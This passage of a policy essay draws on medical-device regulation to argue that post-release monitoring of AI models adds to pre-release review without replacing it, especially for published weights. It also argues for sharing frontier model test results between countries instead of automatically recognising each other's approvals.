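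Monitoring after release is a sound addition to review, but the device evidence does not yet justify replacing review with it. The large gains Grennan and Town found from learning after sale were hypothetical, and the FDA's monitoring network was very slow to start. An AI developer can monitor for misuse from the first day when a model runs on its own computers. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies, so a regulator should rely on monitoring least when a developer plans to publish the weights.

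Countries could also share the work of testing, much as Europe benefited from American stent trials. The estimate of that benefit covers only one product, but the same reasoning applies to AI, because a test done in Washington is just as informative in Brussels if the model and its safeguards are the same. European officials have complained of being left out of some frontier tests, according to Castro. Sharing results would spare developers from repeating tests, and each government could still make its own decision. Automatically accepting another country's approval would be riskier, as Europe learned when a certificate from its most lenient notified body was enough to sell a device across the whole market.
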